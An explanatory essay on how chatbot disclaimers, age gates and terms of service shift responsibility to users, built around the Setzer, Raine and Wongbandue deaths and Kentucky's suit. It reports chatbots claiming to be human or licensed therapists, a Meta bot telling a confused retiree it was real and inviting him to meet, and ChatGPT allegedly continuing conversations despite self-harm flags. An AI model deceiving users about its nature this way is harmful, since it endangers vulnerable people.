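# Disclaimers, Age Gates and Terms of Service: Who Is Responsible When a Chatbot Harms Its User

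## What the notices say and what they are meant to do

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Companies that offer chatbots to the public use notices, which are statements that inform or bind users. A disclaimer is a short line in or near the chat stating that the bot is not a real person or that it can make mistakes. At sign-up, the company asks for the user's age and has the user accept terms of service, the contract that governs use of the product and commonly puts that use at the user's own risk. After a user comes to harm, the company may cite these notices in its defence. People disagree about how much the notices should count in the company's favour, and the answer depends partly on what users read, believe and do.

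### The Setzer case

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. Character.AI is a website and app, run by the Californian company Character Technologies, where users talk to characters, including celebrities, figures from films, life coaches and characters invented by other users. It can serve as a companion chatbot, a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing friendly, romantic or supportive relationship.

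His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, given to a United States Senate subcommittee, Garcia (2025) alleges that the chatbot engaged her son in sexual roleplay, presented itself as a romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She also alleges that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a person who could help, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. No court decided whether these allegations are true. A federal judge let part of the suit go forward in May 2025, and the parties reported a settlement in January 2026.

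Character.AI already had a disclaimer. Until December 2024 it read "everything characters say is made up", according to The Verge's *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens*. Taken literally, that describes the content of the conversation but leaves open whether a person or a program is producing it, since a person at a keyboard can make things up too. Some users did wonder which it was. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opens a separate suit by the state against the company, quotes Character.AI's assurance that its characters are "good at pretending to be real" and treats it as a marketing promise. But the footnote cites a help page for users who suspected that a real person had started typing to them. The company probably meant the sentence to reassure them that nobody had.

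The company revised its notices in stages after Garcia sued. On 23 October 2024 it posted its condolences and a list of new safety features. In a later post, Futurism reported, it promised a "revised disclaimer" to remind users that the chats are not real, and a notification for anyone who had been chatting for an hour. The new wording arrived in December, when a reporter for The Verge found a small note on every character that began "This is an A.I. chatbot and not a real person." It also told users to treat everything the bot says as fiction and not to rely on it as fact or advice.

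So the company had closed the gap in the old wording. But Garcia's complaint is about what the character told her son in the conversation, and the note appears outside it. The Verge's reporter also opened a character named "Therapist", whose tagline described it as a licensed practitioner of cognitive behavioural therapy. Next to the tagline was a yellow box with the warning "this is not a real person or licensed professional". Users of that page had to work out which of the two statements the company meant.

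### The wording of current notices

The December 2024 disclaimer seems to still be in use, though the evidence is thin. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in online terms, listed the same sentences in May 2026 under the title *AI content treated as fiction disclaimer*. It has since withdrawn all its quotations from Character.AI's terms because it could not find the quoted text in any of its stored copies. OpenAI's equivalent for ChatGPT, its general-purpose chatbot, has long been a line near the message box saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Character.AI's note is about what the bot is, while OpenAI's is about whether its answers are correct. Neither mentions that a user might become attached to the bot or get worse while talking to it, which is the kind of harm that Garcia alleges.

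Then comes the question of age. In its terms Character.AI tells anyone under 13, or under 16 in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, "do not sign up for the Services"; the clause appears in Terms.Law's *Score Breakdown by Category* (2026), an automated review of the company's contract. In OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) the minimum is also 13, or higher where a country requires it, and users under 18 must have permission from a parent or guardian. (Garcia alleges that Character.AI marketed its app as safe for children of 12 and older, a year below its own minimum.)

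An age gate is a barrier that relies on the user's own unverified statement of age. It shows users that there is an age limit, but the company learns only what they choose to tell it. The gate also gives the company a record of the user's answer. OpenAI's users must give "accurate and complete information" when they register, so a child who enters a false birth date has broken the contract, and the company can later point to the child's answer.

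Age assurance means checking or estimating a user's age by something other than the user's word, such as an identity document, a face scan or a prediction from behaviour. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would adopt such methods and would close open-ended chat to everyone under 18 by 25 November. Kentucky alleges that children still get in with a false birth date. Terms.Law found in July 2026 that Character.AI's published terms, last updated in August 2025, did not contain the new restriction. A 15-year-old American who read them would conclude that she could use the service, and would not learn that its main feature, open-ended chat, was closed to her.

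The terms of service are the most important of these notices. OpenAI's terms of use forbid "any illegal, harmful, or abusive activity" and do not allow users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". The second prohibition applies to a distressed person who finds a way past the safety messages, even though it reads like a rule against hackers.

The two contracts treat risk similarly. Character.AI's users accept that their use of the service "is at your sole risk". OpenAI's users accept the same for any use of the chatbot's output, and agree not to rely on it as their only source of facts or "as a substitute for professional advice". Reliance here means acting on what a chatbot says, not merely trusting it. OpenAI's terms go further by making the user responsible for "Content". Few people would notice that the terms define this as both what the user types and what the system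 returns, so the user is, on paper, responsible for what the chatbot says.

Both companies limit what they will pay. OpenAI's cap is $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. Character.AI's, on Terms.Law's reading, is $100 or what the user paid, so someone who had subscribed for a year at $9.99 a month could recover at most about $120. Both contracts also bar class actions and send most disputes to arbitration, a private procedure in which an arbitrator replaces the judge and jury. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of signing up. Character.AI also sets a one-year deadline for bringing any claim, and has users release the company from "any and all losses" connected with their use and promise to cover such losses themselves. OpenAI asks only businesses to promise to cover losses.

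OpenAI writes that its limits apply only as far as the law permits, and that some countries and states do not permit them. This qualification is honest, but an ordinary reader cannot tell from the contract which terms bind her.

### Three things a notice can do

A notice can inform the user of something she did not know about the product. It can record her agreement, so that the company can later show she accepted a rule or a risk. It can also give the company a defence when something goes wrong, an argument that it owes nothing or owes less. People who argue about notices often treat a notice that does one of these things as if it also did the others.

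Informing a user and recording her agreement are separate functions, and a notice can do one without the other. Character.AI's hourly notification shows the user how long she has been there but doesn't record any agreement. Under OpenAI's terms, a person agrees "by using our Services", even if she never opens the document.

A second mother testified at the same Senate hearing under the name Jane Doe. In her account, a notice served as a defence without having informed anyone. According to Doe (2025), she sued Character.AI over harm to her son, and the company forced the family into arbitration by arguing that they were bound by a contract he had "supposedly signed" when he was 15. She said the contract capped the company's liability at $100. This is one side's description of a dispute, but if it is correct, the company's argument requires only a record that the boy accepted the terms. He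 need not have read the cap, understood what arbitration is, or learned anything about what the chatbot might do to him. The company also applied the contract to his mother, though Doe does not mention having agreed to it herself.

### What would make a choice informed

If notices are supposed to give users an informed choice, they can be judged by the usual standard for one, which comes from medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the American bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp argue that a patient or research subject authorises what a doctor or scientist does only if she acts intentionally, with substantial understanding of what she is agreeing to, and substantially free of control by others. They treat capacity, the ability to make such a decision, as a threshold that determines whose consent is worth seeking.

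Faden and Beauchamp count a person as free from control even when others persuade her with good reasons. She is not free if she is coerced, or if she is manipulated strongly enough, for instance by someone who distorts her beliefs or exploits a weakness. Understanding and freedom from control both come in degrees, and consent requires them to be "substantial" rather than complete. Nobody understands everything about a surgical operation, so a standard that required complete understanding would rule out all consent.

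An informed choice about a chatbot, then, requires that the user understand the relevant risk, be able to decide, and be free of pressure or manipulation. Each condition raises a separate doubt in a case like Setzer's. He may have known that the character was fictional without knowing what months of conversation with it could do to him. He was 14, which raises doubt about his ability to make that decision. Garcia alleges that the company designed its chatbots to "love bomb" users and exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities. If that is true, the third condition was not met, and a better-worded disclaimer would not have fixed that.

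Faden and Beauchamp also separate two senses of informed consent. In the first, a person consents when she meets the conditions just described. In the second, she consents when she satisfies an institution's rules, for example by signing a hospital's form. A patient can sign the form without understanding it, or understand and agree to the treatment without signing. Clicking "I agree" is consent in the second sense. Finding out whether it is ever consent in the first sense requires studying users.

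### Blame, cost and some legal terms

Responsibility for a harm can mean being to blame for it or bearing the loss. A person is to blame if she did wrong and has no good excuse, and she bears the loss if she suffers it herself or has to compensate someone else for it. The two often go together, but an insurer pays for a house fire it did nothing to cause, and a manufacturer may owe compensation for a dangerous product even if it took every care.

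Chatbot companies use notices to shift both the cost of a harm and the blame for it to the user. A $100 cap on liability moves the cost to the user and her family without suggesting that she did anything wrong. Rules on permitted use let the company argue that the user broke them and is therefore to blame. OpenAI made an argument of this kind in answering the suit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. *Responsibility transfer* here means the claim that, because of a notice, the user rather than the company should bear the cost or take the blame. Someone might reasonably accept that a notice shifts the cost but not the blame, or the reverse.

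*Assumption of risk* is the legal defence that the injured person knew of a danger and freely accepted it. The textbook example is a spectator hit by a stray ball at a baseball game. A waiver signed before a parachute jump puts the same kind of acceptance in writing. A *liability clause* is a contract term that limits or excludes what the company must pay for harm. Unlike assumption of risk, it does not require the user to have known of any particular danger.

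The injured side uses the other two terms. *Failure to warn* is the claim that a product was unsafe because its maker gave no adequate warning of a danger. A *design defect* is a flaw in the plan of a product, present in every copy, for which its maker can be liable. A disclaimer that names the right danger is an obvious reply to a failure-to-warn claim. It is a weaker reply to a design defect claim, because the complaint there is that the company should have built something different.

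### Three positions

People hold roughly three views about chatbot notices. The first is that a clear notice leaves the choice with the user, so a competent person who has been told what the product is and uses it anyway is responsible for what follows. The second is that notices mainly shift blame to the user, since companies write them with a later dispute in mind and know that hardly anyone will read or heed them. The third is that a notice can shift responsibility only if the company had already done what it reasonably could to make the product safe, and the user understood the risk that caused the harm, was able to decide whether to take it, and decided without being manipulated.

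## The view that a clear notice leaves the choice with the user

On this view, a company that tells people plainly what its product is and where it fails has treated them as adults, and what they then do with it is their own responsibility. OpenAI took a version of this position on 25 November 2025, in its answer to the lawsuit Matthew and Maria Raine brought over the death of their son Adam. The arguments for the view are much older than chatbots, and some can be made more strongly than OpenAI made them, but the Raine case shows what the view implies in practice.

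### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025, at 16. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, design defects and failure to warn. They allege that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death.

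OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and said that a "full reading of his chat history" would show this, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said Raine told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, quotes OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT directed him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals more than 100 times". OpenAI also said he told the chatbot that he had repeatedly asked people around him for help and been ignored.

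OpenAI also relied on its contract. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, an NBC News report reposted by 1001rss, the company cited three rules that Raine appeared to have broken: the requirement of parental consent, the ban on bypassing safety measures, and the ban on using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". The age rule allows minors to use ChatGPT with parental consent, so whether Raine broke it depends on what his parents had allowed. Asianet Newsable wrongly described it as a flat ban on minors. OpenAI also cited its "sole risk" clause.

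The ban on self-harm is in a separate document, the Usage Policies. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's lawyers explaining that the terms of use require users to comply with those policies. At least in the current version of the terms, someone who read all of them would not see the ban unless she also followed the link.

OpenAI argued that if the death had any "cause", Raine's own "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had contributed to it, as had his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and other people's failure to respond to his "obvious signs of distress". Defence lawyers routinely plead everything that might help, so this list is probably not OpenAI's considered view of responsibility. Still, it is hard to see how the company could call a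 use unforeseeable when it had written a rule against it.

OpenAI's denial of causation does not depend on any notice, because if ChatGPT contributed nothing to the death, OpenAI owes nothing regardless of its terms. The rest of its answer shifts responsibility to the user, assigning blame through the broken rules and cost through the "sole risk" clause.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called OpenAI's answer "disturbing" and objected that it blamed Raine for "engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act". This refers to an allegation in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed before OpenAI answered. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, and that in May 2024 OpenAI told the model instead to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to quit the conversation. OpenAI could reply that its rule forbids seeking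 help with self-harm but not talking about despair. That distinction is fair on paper, but a boy who does both in the same conversation is unlikely to know when he has broken the rule.

In the complaint, the family also alleges that OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory, a feature that stores facts about the user, had allegedly recorded that he was 16. OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, according to Edelson PC, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted song lyrics.

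Both sides' figures could be right. The family accepts that the chatbot gave Raine a suicide hotline number several times and that he got past the safety messages, but disputes that this was enough for OpenAI to do. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI replied that the original complaint had used "selective portions of his chats". It gave the court the transcripts under seal, so outsiders could not check either count, though by December the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

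### Risks that adults may take

*On Liberty* (1859), by the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, is the classic defence of letting people take their own risks. Mill held that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that his "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." One of his reasons was that a person usually knows his own circumstances better, and cares more about his own welfare, than any official does. He also thought that choosing one's own way of life is valuable even for someone who chooses badly.

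Applied to chatbots, the argument is that adults may take risks with their own lives and interests, and the risks of talking to a chatbot fall mainly on the user. A clear notice tells her what she needs to know to decide whether they are worth taking. If the state then keeps the product from everyone because a few users will come to harm, it acts paternalistically. For their own good, it overrides the choices of all the people who understood the risks and wanted to take them.

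Mill accepted compulsory warning labels on dangerous drugs, since no buyer could wish not to know what he had bought. But he thought buyers should not always need a doctor's certificate, because this would make the drugs expensive and sometimes impossible to get for good uses. He also argued that a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him decide.

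The legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria* (no wrong is done to one who consents) supports the same conclusion. It comes from Roman law and underlies the defence of assumption of risk. Mill was asking what the state may forbid, whereas the maxim concerns who can complain afterwards. Someone can consistently hold that adults should be free to skydive and that the manufacturer should pay when a parachute fails to open. So if Mill is right, OpenAI should be free to offer ChatGPT to adults, but it doesn't follow that an injured user must bear the loss. Under the maxim, she must bear it only if she accepted the particular risk that injured her.

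Mill limited his principle to adults. In the bridge example he also made an exception for anyone who is "a child, or delirious, or in some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from reflecting. Raine was 16 and, on both sides' accounts, suicidal, so the exception covers him because of both his age and his state of mind. The exception can also apply to adults. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Two lawsuits allege that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and in April 2026 a federal judge let one of them continue on a procedural point, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. If the allegations are true, Soelberg was an adult who could not be expected to heed a warning. The argument doesn't apply to his mother at all, because a user's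 consent cannot cover harm to somebody else.

That leaves most adults on most days, but a person can drop out of that group while using the product. Raine signed up as a student who wanted help with geometry. An adult may likewise accept the terms while well and fall ill a year later, which makes her earlier agreement poor evidence of what she is willing to risk now.

### Who can avoid the harm more cheaply

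An economic argument reaches a similar conclusion without relying on liberty. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that accident law should minimise the sum of the cost of accidents and the cost of avoiding them. One way to do this is to make the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost, bear the loss regardless of blame. That party then has a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention is worth the money.

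Suppose a chatbot suggests a salad dressing containing sesame to a thousand people, one of whom is allergic. She knows about her allergy and can read the ingredients for a few cents' worth of her time. The company doesn't know which user she is. If it asks all thousand about their allergies, and each answer takes a cent's worth of time, the total cost is ten dollars. The allergic user can avoid the harm more cheaply than the company can, and a short reminder to check the ingredients lowers her cost further.

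A chatbot user knows her age, illnesses and medicines, and what she plans to do with the answer. The company often knows none of this. In its terms, OpenAI tells users to evaluate output for "appropriateness for your use case", which is reasonable advice when only the user knows the use. The company could find out more only by questioning everyone, including the many who would rather not tell a technology company about their health.

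However, the argument depends on who knows what, and Raine's family alleges that OpenAI knew a good deal. If its systems had recorded his age and flagged hundreds of his messages, the company didn't need to question anyone. OpenAI said in its defence that people had ignored his cries for help, and it knew even this from what he had typed into ChatGPT.

In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff restated the test to say that the loss should fall on whoever is better placed both to compare the costs and to act on the comparison. Under that test, knowing about a risk isn't enough to make the user bear the loss. A suicidal person may know better than anyone that he is ill, but the illness may be what stops him from protecting himself.

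The complaint alleges that the moderation software scored the last image Raine uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk, a detail that helps OpenAI. The family presents this as a failure of the product, which it was if the allegation is true. But it also suggests that detecting a crisis is harder than one might think from the figure of 377, and a company that acts on weaker signals will interrupt more people who are in no danger. This would be a good answer if the case depended on a single image, but it is much less convincing against months of rising flags.

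Companies also know things that users cannot find out. Edelson PC quotes a post that OpenAI published on the day the family first sued, in which the company wrote that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Only someone who can study a great many conversations can learn this, and ChatGPT's disclaimer does not mention it. A user is hardly the party best placed to avoid a danger she doesn't know about when the company does.

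A parent may be the person who can most easily prevent harm to a child, which is the best reason for OpenAI's rule on parental consent. Parents can notice that a boy has stopped sleeping, but they can't see his chats. OpenAI announced parental controls only after the Raines sued. These let parents limit a teenager's use and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects that he may be in distress. OpenAI could have made it easier for the Raines to prevent harm by offering these controls earlier.

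### What other users would lose

ChatGPT is useful even though it is often wrong. OpenAI attributes its errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning", and no company can promise to remove them all. If courts treated every notice as void, a company might have to pay for any error that anyone acted on, across a huge number of conversations. The company could respond by raising its prices, withdrawing the product, or making the chatbot refuse all questions about medicine, law or distress. People who can't afford a doctor or a lawyer would lose the most.

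Altman made a narrower version of this argument in October 2025. He said that restrictions OpenAI had introduced because of mental health concerns made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", and that the company would relax them. Such restrictions might also be bad for some people in distress, since a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide may turn away someone who has not yet dared to tell anybody else.

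This is a persuasive objection to voiding all notices, but courts can enforce some and not others. OpenAI could be liable for continuing a conversation with a 16-year-old after hundreds of warnings from its own software, without being liable whenever ChatGPT explains a tax form badly to an adult. Altman seems to think that the company can treat minors and adults differently. PC Gamer reports that, a month before he announced the looser rules, he had said ChatGPT would no longer discuss suicide with users under 18. This requires the company to tell minors from adults, which it will sometimes get wrong, but those mistakes would do far less harm than losing the product.

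The argument also does not justify making injured users bear the whole loss. If a million people benefit from a product and ten are seriously harmed, that is a reason to keep the product, but the company could still insure against the loss and charge everyone slightly more. Defenders of notices reply that careful users would then be paying for careless ones. That objection is reasonable when an adult ignores a warning and loses money, but weak when the injured user is a child.

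### The right to receive fiction

Character Technologies defended itself on different grounds in January 2025, when it asked the court to dismiss Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. It relied on the First Amendment to the United States Constitution, which protects people who want to hear or read something as well as people who want to say it. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?* (Calvert, 2025), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, sets out the company's argument. The company said that Character.AI users choose to take part in fiction and have a right to receive it, and that the changes Garcia wanted the court to order would make the characters less engaging and less lifelike for everybody. It also said that a victory for her would have a "chilling effect", meaning other companies would hold back lawful speech for fear of being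 sued.

Calvert calls the argument "critical" because the listener is a human being with rights whoever is speaking, so a court can avoid the awkward question of whether the speaker is the chatbot or the people who built it. The company also cited a long line of cases in which courts had dismissed suits blaming films, music or other media for a death.

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech organisation, bases its argument on the output rather than the listener. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, the First Amendment must protect what an AI system produces, just as it protects expression "created with any other tool". After the judge let the suit go ahead and declined to hold that such output is speech, FIRE filed a brief supporting an immediate appeal.

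If this argument works, the company hardly needs a disclaimer, just as a novelist doesn't need to print "none of this happened" on every page. A disclaimer adds evidence that the user knew they were choosing fiction. That evidence is weak in Setzer's case, because Garcia alleges that he came to confuse the fiction with reality. It is weaker still when a character claims to be a licensed therapist, because a user may take that as a fact about the service rather than part of the story.

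The argument has one advantage over Mill's in that it also applies to people under 18. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the United States Supreme Court struck down a Californian law against selling violent video games to minors, holding that minors have speech rights of their own. But states may still keep some sexual material from minors, and Garcia alleges sexual roleplay. The argument also covers only harm that comes from the content of the speech. It doesn't cover her complaint about the missing alert to an adult, because the company could have added one without changing any story.

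### A doubtful fact and a person in crisis

In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Few people would want OpenAI to pay that fine. The lawyers were competent adults who knew what the citations were for and could have looked them up in minutes. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes covers exactly this kind of error. OpenAI's warnings also counted in its favour in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia defamation case over a false statement ChatGPT had produced. The case for the company would be weaker if the user had no practical way to check the fact, or if the company had advertised its answers as reliable.

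The position is strong here because the reader is able to follow the notice and check. It is much less clear what Raine could have been expected to do in response to a notice. OpenAI faulted him for failing to "heed warnings" and "obtain help", but someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to do either, and he was also a child.

The referrals to help are the best part of OpenAI's answer, because they offered him something when he needed it, which the terms of use did not. But he was a suicidal 16-year-old, so each referral that failed was also evidence that referrals were not working. If an adult in full control of herself had declined help a hundred times, many people would say the company had done its share. OpenAI's current terms, which took effect after his death, let the company suspend an account if its use could harm users or anyone else. They also provide that failing to enforce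 a rule does not waive the right to enforce it later, so the company can leave a forbidden conversation running and still cite the rule afterwards.

Many adults fall between the lawyers and Raine, and their cases are harder. A lonely man of 40, for example, might talk to a companion chatbot every evening. He knows it is software and enjoys its company, but he slowly sees less of his friends. Mill would have had others warn him and then leave him alone, and it is hard to see who else should decide how he spends his evenings. But the warning would have to mention the danger he is in, and neither Character.AI's disclaimer nor OpenAI's does. Anyone who thinks a clear notice leaves the choice with him should want both companies to tell him that some users become attached to the chatbot and withdraw from other people.

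## The view that notices mainly move blame to the user

Adding a sentence about attachment would cost the companies almost nothing. People who distrust notices doubt that it would help the lonely man much, and expect it to be more useful to the company if his family ever sued. Part of their case comes from American legal scholars who wrote about contracts and disclosure years before ChatGPT, and another part applies only to a product that can talk.

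### Terms without agreement

Margaret Jane Radin argues in *Boilerplate* (2013) that mass-produced contract terms take legal rights away from people who never really agreed to give them up. The usual reason for enforcing a contract is that both sides chose it. Radin describes how courts still rely on this reason but require less and less choice, until a click, or merely a chance to find the terms, can count as consent. A customer can then "consent" without knowing there was anything to consent to. Radin calls this sheer ignorance and treats it, like coercion and fraud, as an absence of consent.

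She also objects on democratic grounds. Legislatures and courts have decided that an injured person may sue, often before a jury and sometimes together with others. If one hiker signs away that right to a mountain guide, the law doesn't change for anyone else. But when a company puts the same waiver in its contract with millions of customers, it in effect replaces public law with its own, because the right still exists in law but hardly anyone in that market can use it.

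Radin proposes that courts ask how important the waived right is, how good the consent was, and how widely the company uses the waiver, rather than void all fine print. A ban on reselling a chatbot service would pass easily. The contract in Jane Doe's account would do badly on all three questions, because it allegedly capped a seriously harmed boy's claim at $100, based on a sign-up at age 15, under terms the company offers to everyone.

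### Why better disclosure may not help

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that telling people more clearly what they are accepting has failed as a remedy nearly everywhere lawmakers have tried it, from mortgages to medical consent to online privacy. They criticize mandated disclosure, a rule that makes one party give another information so that the second can decide well.

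Such a rule works only if lawmakers pick the information that matters, the company presents it clearly, and the user notices it, understands it and acts on it. If each of these five steps succeeds 70% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed together about 17% of the time. Improving the wording alone will therefore not make the rule work.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that a single notice can be too long to absorb, and that people meet too many notices from different companies to attend to them all. Shortening a notice helps only with the first problem, and it leaves out things the user may need. Character.AI's disclaimer is easy to read partly because it doesn't mention attachment, arbitration or the weakness of safeguards in long conversations. If it covered all of these, it would soon resemble the terms of service.

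On this view, lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it is cheap and offends almost nobody. Companies usually prefer it to a rule about the product itself. Disclosure can also leave the user worse off, because the company can answer her complaint by saying it warned her.

The two books only partly support each other. Ben-Shahar reviewed Radin's book in 2014 and defended boilerplate, arguing that stricter rules would raise prices for customers who might prefer the cheaper product with the harsher terms. The case against chatbot notices therefore needs both Ben-Shahar and Schneider's premise that notices fail to inform and Radin's premise that a term which has informed nobody should not take away an important right. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is also strongest against long documents about complicated choices, and weaker against "this is not a real person", which is one fact in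 a few words.

### A product that can contradict its label

A chatbot can talk the user out of believing even that short notice, a problem that a warning on a ladder does not have. The disclaimer is the same for everyone and usually sits at the edge of the screen, while the character replies to a particular user's doubt when she has it, in the voice of someone she may have come to trust. If the disclaimer says the character is not a person and the character insists that it is, the character is better placed to persuade her.

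American advertising rules already deal with a similar conflict. In *.com Disclosures* (2013), the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, advises companies that a disclosure can qualify a claim but cannot make a false claim acceptable. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's statement about itself, even though it is not an advertisement in the ordinary sense, because the company supplies both the chatbot's statement and the notice that contradicts it, and knows which is false.

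The best defence of a chatbot character that claims to be human is that it is playing a part. An actor who says he is the Prince of Denmark deceives nobody, and Character.AI's instruction to treat everything as fiction also covers a character's claim to be human. This defence works when the user is playing along but fails when the user sincerely wants to know, and "are you real?" can be asked in either case. A company could train its chatbots to drop the part whenever someone asks. The training would sometimes fail, and it would spoil some stories, but giving users an honest answer matters more than preserving the fiction.

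### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

Thongbue Wongbandue was a 76-year-old retired chef in Piscataway, New Jersey. A stroke in 2017 had ended his career, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had got lost in his own neighbourhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the first available appointment was three months away. Horwitz (2025) told his story for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using interviews with the family and the transcript of his chats.

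He had been exchanging messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", a chatbot made by Facebook's owner, Meta. His first message was just the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and his daughter said that every reply from the chatbot after that was flirtatious. In often garbled messages, he told the chatbot that he liked it, and that he had had a stroke and was confused. It said it had feelings for him "beyond just sisterly love" and proposed a meeting. He had not asked for romantic roleplay, and he suggested that they meet before going any further.

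He then asked repeatedly whether Billie was real. The chatbot answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a New York address and a door code. On the evening of 25 March 2025 he hurried off with a suitcase to catch a train. He fell near a car park on the way, injured his head and neck, and died three days later.

Meta had put notices on the screen. The conversation began under the text "Messages are generated by AI. Some may be inaccurate or inappropriate," but Billie's first few messages pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under the name, and beside the profile picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. When Wongbandue asked his question, the small "AI" was the only notice still in view, and the check mark and the direct answer he received both counted against it.

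Wongbandue's illness casts doubt on whether he had the capacity that Faden and Beauchamp require for consent, so his carrying on under an "AI" label is poor evidence that he accepted anything. A defender of notices could reply that the label is adequate for nearly everyone and that no company can write for a reader in his condition. This reply has some force, since a healthier man might have doubted an address on "123 Main Street". But Wongbandue asked several times whether the chatbot was real. Despite his illness, he had the doubt that a disclaimer is supposed to raise, and the chatbot's answer apparently removed it. He had also typed that he was confused, so Meta's system had received the information that called for treating him differently.

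His daughter, Julie, thinks he probably would not have believed that a woman was waiting for him if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can check this, and Linda and Julie had already tried and failed to talk him out of the trip. But none of his family knew that his friend was a chatbot, and Linda feared that a robber was luring him. When Julie looked at his phone the next day and said that Billie was an AI, Linda answered, "It's a what?" She may only have been astonished, or the term "AI" may have meant little to her.

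Meta's rules allowed the chatbot's answer. According to Horwitz, the company's internal standards for chatbot behaviour ran to more than 200 pages and did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be people or proposing to meet. They also permitted false medical information, because no policy required accuracy. This makes the disclaimer about inaccuracy look worse, since Meta had decided not to forbid some errors, while OpenAI can at least plead that it cannot remove them all. Two people told Horwitz that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found Billie still inviting users on dates.

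Meta declined to comment on the death. Horwitz's account doesn't suggest that Meta blamed Wongbandue or cited the notice against him, so the case is evidence that a notice can fail to inform, but only indirect evidence about blame. *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (Browning, 2026), a law journal article, also describes the case but relies on the Reuters report, so it isn't independent evidence. Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, adds that companies have strong incentives to give their companion chatbots a "personal touch" that keeps people talking, because they use the conversations to improve the chatbots. A chatbot that admits to being software whenever someone asks may keep fewer people talking.

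### Kentucky's complaint against Character.AI

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, makes the argument from contradiction in his suit against Character.AI, which he brought for the state under its consumer protection law. He filed it in January 2026 with many passages blacked out and filed an unredacted version on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. Kentucky never accepted Character.AI's terms, so the company cannot easily use the arbitration clause or the $100 cap against the state.

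The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the company added "form disclaimers" which its chatbots may "contradict, and therefore negate" by telling users that they are genuine. He relies on a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for children. He also alleges that the company designed its characters to make users believe they were talking to a real person, and cites user reviews posted in Apple's app store in August 2024. Those reviews predate the December 2024 disclaimer, so they can't show that the new wording fails.

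The allegation about human-like design is stronger when it concerns users' feeling of being understood. Coleman quotes a 2025 advisory from the American Psychological Association, which warned that adolescents may struggle to tell a chatbot's simulated empathy from human understanding. A teenager could know that the chatbot is software and still feel that it understands her. A clearer disclaimer can correct a mistake about what the chatbot is, but it may not change that feeling.

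Kentucky alleges that until late 2025 Character.AI used only an age gate to keep children out. In October 2025 the company announced that it would start identifying users under 18, which Coleman took as a sign that it had not known who they were. He cites a *60 Minutes* report from that December in which researchers still got in with a false age. According to Browning, Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, five million euros in May 2025 for failings that included having no means of verifying age, although the company described the chatbot as meant for adults.

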